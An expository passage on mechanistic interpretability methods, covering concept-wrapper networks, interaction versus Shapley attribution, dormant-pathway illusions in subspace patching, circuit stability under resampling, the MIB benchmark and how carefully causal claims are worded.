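To test a trained network, Rountree and colleagues compared inputs that differ in one concept, such as "climb" in place of "dive", and measured how much each of the other concept vectors contributed to the change in output. A concept absent from both inputs should contribute nothing. The table gives the share of the effect that came from concepts that were present. The earlier model is the Concept Wrapper Network for aircraft and driving, and a concept bottleneck model for birds.

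| Task | New network | Same network without the causal training terms | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Simulated car racing | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Identifying bird species | not trained | 91.3% | 41.6% |

On the bird task they used a simpler test, in which they set one concept at a time to absent.

The earlier aircraft model recognised the concepts with at least 91% accuracy, yet its share was only 50%, as expected if the effect were spread evenly over four concepts, two of which are present. Predicting a concept correctly is therefore poor evidence that the output depends on it. Similarly, in a separate set of runs, mislabelling 10% of the training data reduced the share for aircraft from 97.3% to 71.6% but barely changed accuracy.

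Most of the improvement comes from the architecture, in which an absent concept has a vector close to zero. The causal training terms add 6.4 points for aircraft and 2.3 for car racing, but the 95% intervals with and without them overlap in both cases. The share doesn't measure whether the concepts' effects are additive, because two present concepts could interact strongly and still account for the whole effect.

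### Removing the interaction or reporting it

One of the training terms penalises the network when the concepts' contributions don't sum to the total. Rountree and colleagues want the contributions to be independent of each other so that people who test or certify an aircraft can rely on them. A tester can check the contribution of "climb" once if it is a fixed amount, but has to check every combination of concepts if it depends on the other three.

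Another of their training terms makes this goal harder to reach. It penalises any change in the output when an absent concept's vector is replaced with one that represents its presence. In an additive network, inserting a realistic "climb" vector would change the output by the same amount whatever else was present, so it couldn't have a large effect on inputs where the aircraft climbs and none on the others. The two terms seem compatible only because the additivity term applies to combinations that occur in training, so the concepts can still interact in other combinations.

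Vansteelandt and Daniel take the opposite view of their own remainder, saying it "may be of primary scientific interest". In the breast cancer data, it was as large as the effect through stage and age, and it pointed to a decision hospitals could change. The same argument applies to the circuit for indirect object identification, where interactions showed that the S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads.

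Averaging would hide such a dependence. Suppose two heads together raise the logit difference by 1. Each head's Shapley value is 0.5 whether the model needs both heads or either one is enough, so Shapley values, unlike noising and denoising, can't distinguish a chain from a backup.

For a network that already exists, it seems better to report the interaction. A Shapley value can summarize the two indirect effects alongside them, but it can't replace them. Training a new network to have less interaction is a reasonable engineering choice, as long as nobody presents the result as an explanation of the original. The effects that Rountree and colleagues report describe the layers they added, which imitate the original policy. In car racing, these layers imitated it less exactly than the earlier model did (mean squared error of 0.042 compared with 0.0015), though both could complete the task.

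### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a component, such as one direction in its activation vector. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can change behaviour in the intended way even if the network never uses that direction to produce the behaviour.

To patch a direction v of length 1 from prompt A into prompt B, the researcher measures how far each activation extends along v and adds the difference:

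patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) v

Here p_A and p_B are the two lengths. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was on B.

In a toy example, a network receives a number x, computes three hidden numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output is always x, and all the information about x reaches it through h₃. The number h₁ is causally disconnected because it varies with the input but has no influence on the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is called dormant because it is 0 for every input.

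Now patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so p_A = 5/√2 and p_B = 1/√2.
2. The difference times v is (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network produces for x = 5.

The patch succeeds completely without changing h₃. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would do nothing, because the output doesn't depend on h₁ and h₂ is zero on both inputs. Patching along the diagonal works because the difference in h₁ moves h₂ to a value it never has in normal operation.

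The experiment measures the patch's effect correctly, without confounding, but the assumption that the direction is a mediator is false. The input changes h₁ but not h₂, and h₂ can change the output but h₁ can't. Patching a whole component can't create this particular hybrid, because it inserts an output that the network actually computed on another prompt.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, using pairs of indirect object identification prompts that differ only in which name comes first. The S-inhibition heads signal the position of the repeated name to the name movers. To find a direction that carries this signal, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it makes the model choose the other name. They applied it both to the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and to the residual stream after that layer.

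| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A reduction in logit difference of more than 100% means the model prefers the other name on average. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the patch left out the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. That part can't affect the output by itself, so the patch's effect depended on using it to activate a dormant pathway.

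A larger effect from patching one direction than from patching the whole vector does not prove the illusion. Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the residual stream too, but they accept that direction as genuine because other evidence supports it. For example, they derived another direction from what changes the name movers' attention, without training on the model's answers, and patching it reduced the logit difference by 111.5%.

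The second case Makelov and colleagues study is factual recall, in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Some researchers change such facts with a rank-one edit, which adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction implies an equivalent rank-one edit, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. This would explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that edits succeed even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. It also means that a successful edit is not good evidence of where a model stores a fact.

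### Finding the circuit again with other prompts

A component's effect may be real on the prompts a researcher used but not typical of the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much circuits change when the data change. The study tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and the greater-than task.

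In one study, researchers first patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, using noising. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. Patching every edge is slow, so most circuit-finding methods approximate the effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the slope of the outcome with respect to that activation. When the researchers used the simplest such method, edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

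They then used a refined version of this method to find whole circuits. For each model and task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed (a bootstrap), and used each one to find a circuit. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

| How the data changed | Average Jaccard index | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
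|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset for the same task | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

At an index of 0.561, two circuits of 20 edges would share about 14 of them. Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust. But a new dataset is also a new sample, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain why new datasets produced more stable circuits than resampled ones.

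Analytical choices mattered even more. In the instruction-trained Llama model, seven search configurations produced circuits of 10 to 33 edges for the greater-than task. One of these circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the median circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples. This threshold is hard to apply to small circuits, because two six-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an index of only 0.71. They acknowledge that the index also counts every edge equally, so a stable core with changing edges around it can look unstable. Someone making a claim about a single component could instead report the share of resampled circuits that contain it and intervals for its pure and total effects.

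Resampling doesn't detect interaction, because an additive component can have very different effects on different prompts, and a strongly interacting component can appear in every circuit. Resampling also can't correct a poor choice of comparison, because every resample uses the same kind of corrupted prompt.

### What a benchmark can settle

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and co-authors released in 2025, compares methods on shared tasks and models. In one part, each method selects circuits of several sizes. The benchmark replaces the activations outside each circuit with those from another prompt and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. In the other part, each method selects features meant to carry a given variable, and the benchmark patches those features to test whether the answer changes as predicted.

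MIB scores whole circuits, so it can show that one method finds better circuits than another but can't establish the role of one head. A circuit may score well even if it omits a backup head that matters only after other heads fail, or includes a head that contributes nothing. The score also depends on a bypass from the other prompt. In the part of MIB about variables, a patch that activates a dormant pathway could count as a success.

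### Wording the claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a paper should specify the quantity it estimates, the kind of intervention it uses, and the explanations that fit its evidence equally well. A result from activation patching is then a claim about a particular replacement on a particular set of prompts. "This is the circuit for the task" is a stronger claim, because it implies that no other circuit would suffice.

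One study examined how often papers' claims go beyond their methods. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, collected 186 claims from 50 papers and classified each claim's method and wording as concerning association, intervention or what would have happened otherwise. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5% used words that readers can take to mean more than the method supports. The average rate for papers on circuit discovery was 64%.

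These figures depend on how one reads ordinary scientific language. The annotation treats "encodes" and "the circuit" as strong causal claims even when a paper uses them as conventional names. If claims that rest only on such conventions are treated as harmless, the overall rate falls to 47.0%. Seven language models repeated the classification with only moderate agreement, and people checked the details of just 43 claims. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers could misunderstand papers and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

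They also argue that patching can show that a component is sufficient but not that it is necessary, because necessity concerns what would have happened on a specific input. This seems too strict for a network that anyone can run again on the same input. Noising a head shows exactly what would have happened on that prompt with that replacement. The hard part is extending the result to other replacements and prompts, and they agree that using both noising and denoising is a practical step towards that.

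For the head in the example with Anna and Ben, each of these claims needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Its clean output raises the logit difference by 1.0 in the corrupted run | Denoising |
| Replacing its output lowers the logit difference by 1.5 in the clean run | Noising |
| Its contribution doesn't depend on the rest of the model | Equal effects prompt by prompt, under several kinds of corruption that change both the head and its bypass |
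| The model can't do the task without it | Failure on the task under several kinds of replacement, across the prompts the claim covers |
| It is the only component that does this job | A search for substitutes, including joint removal of heads |
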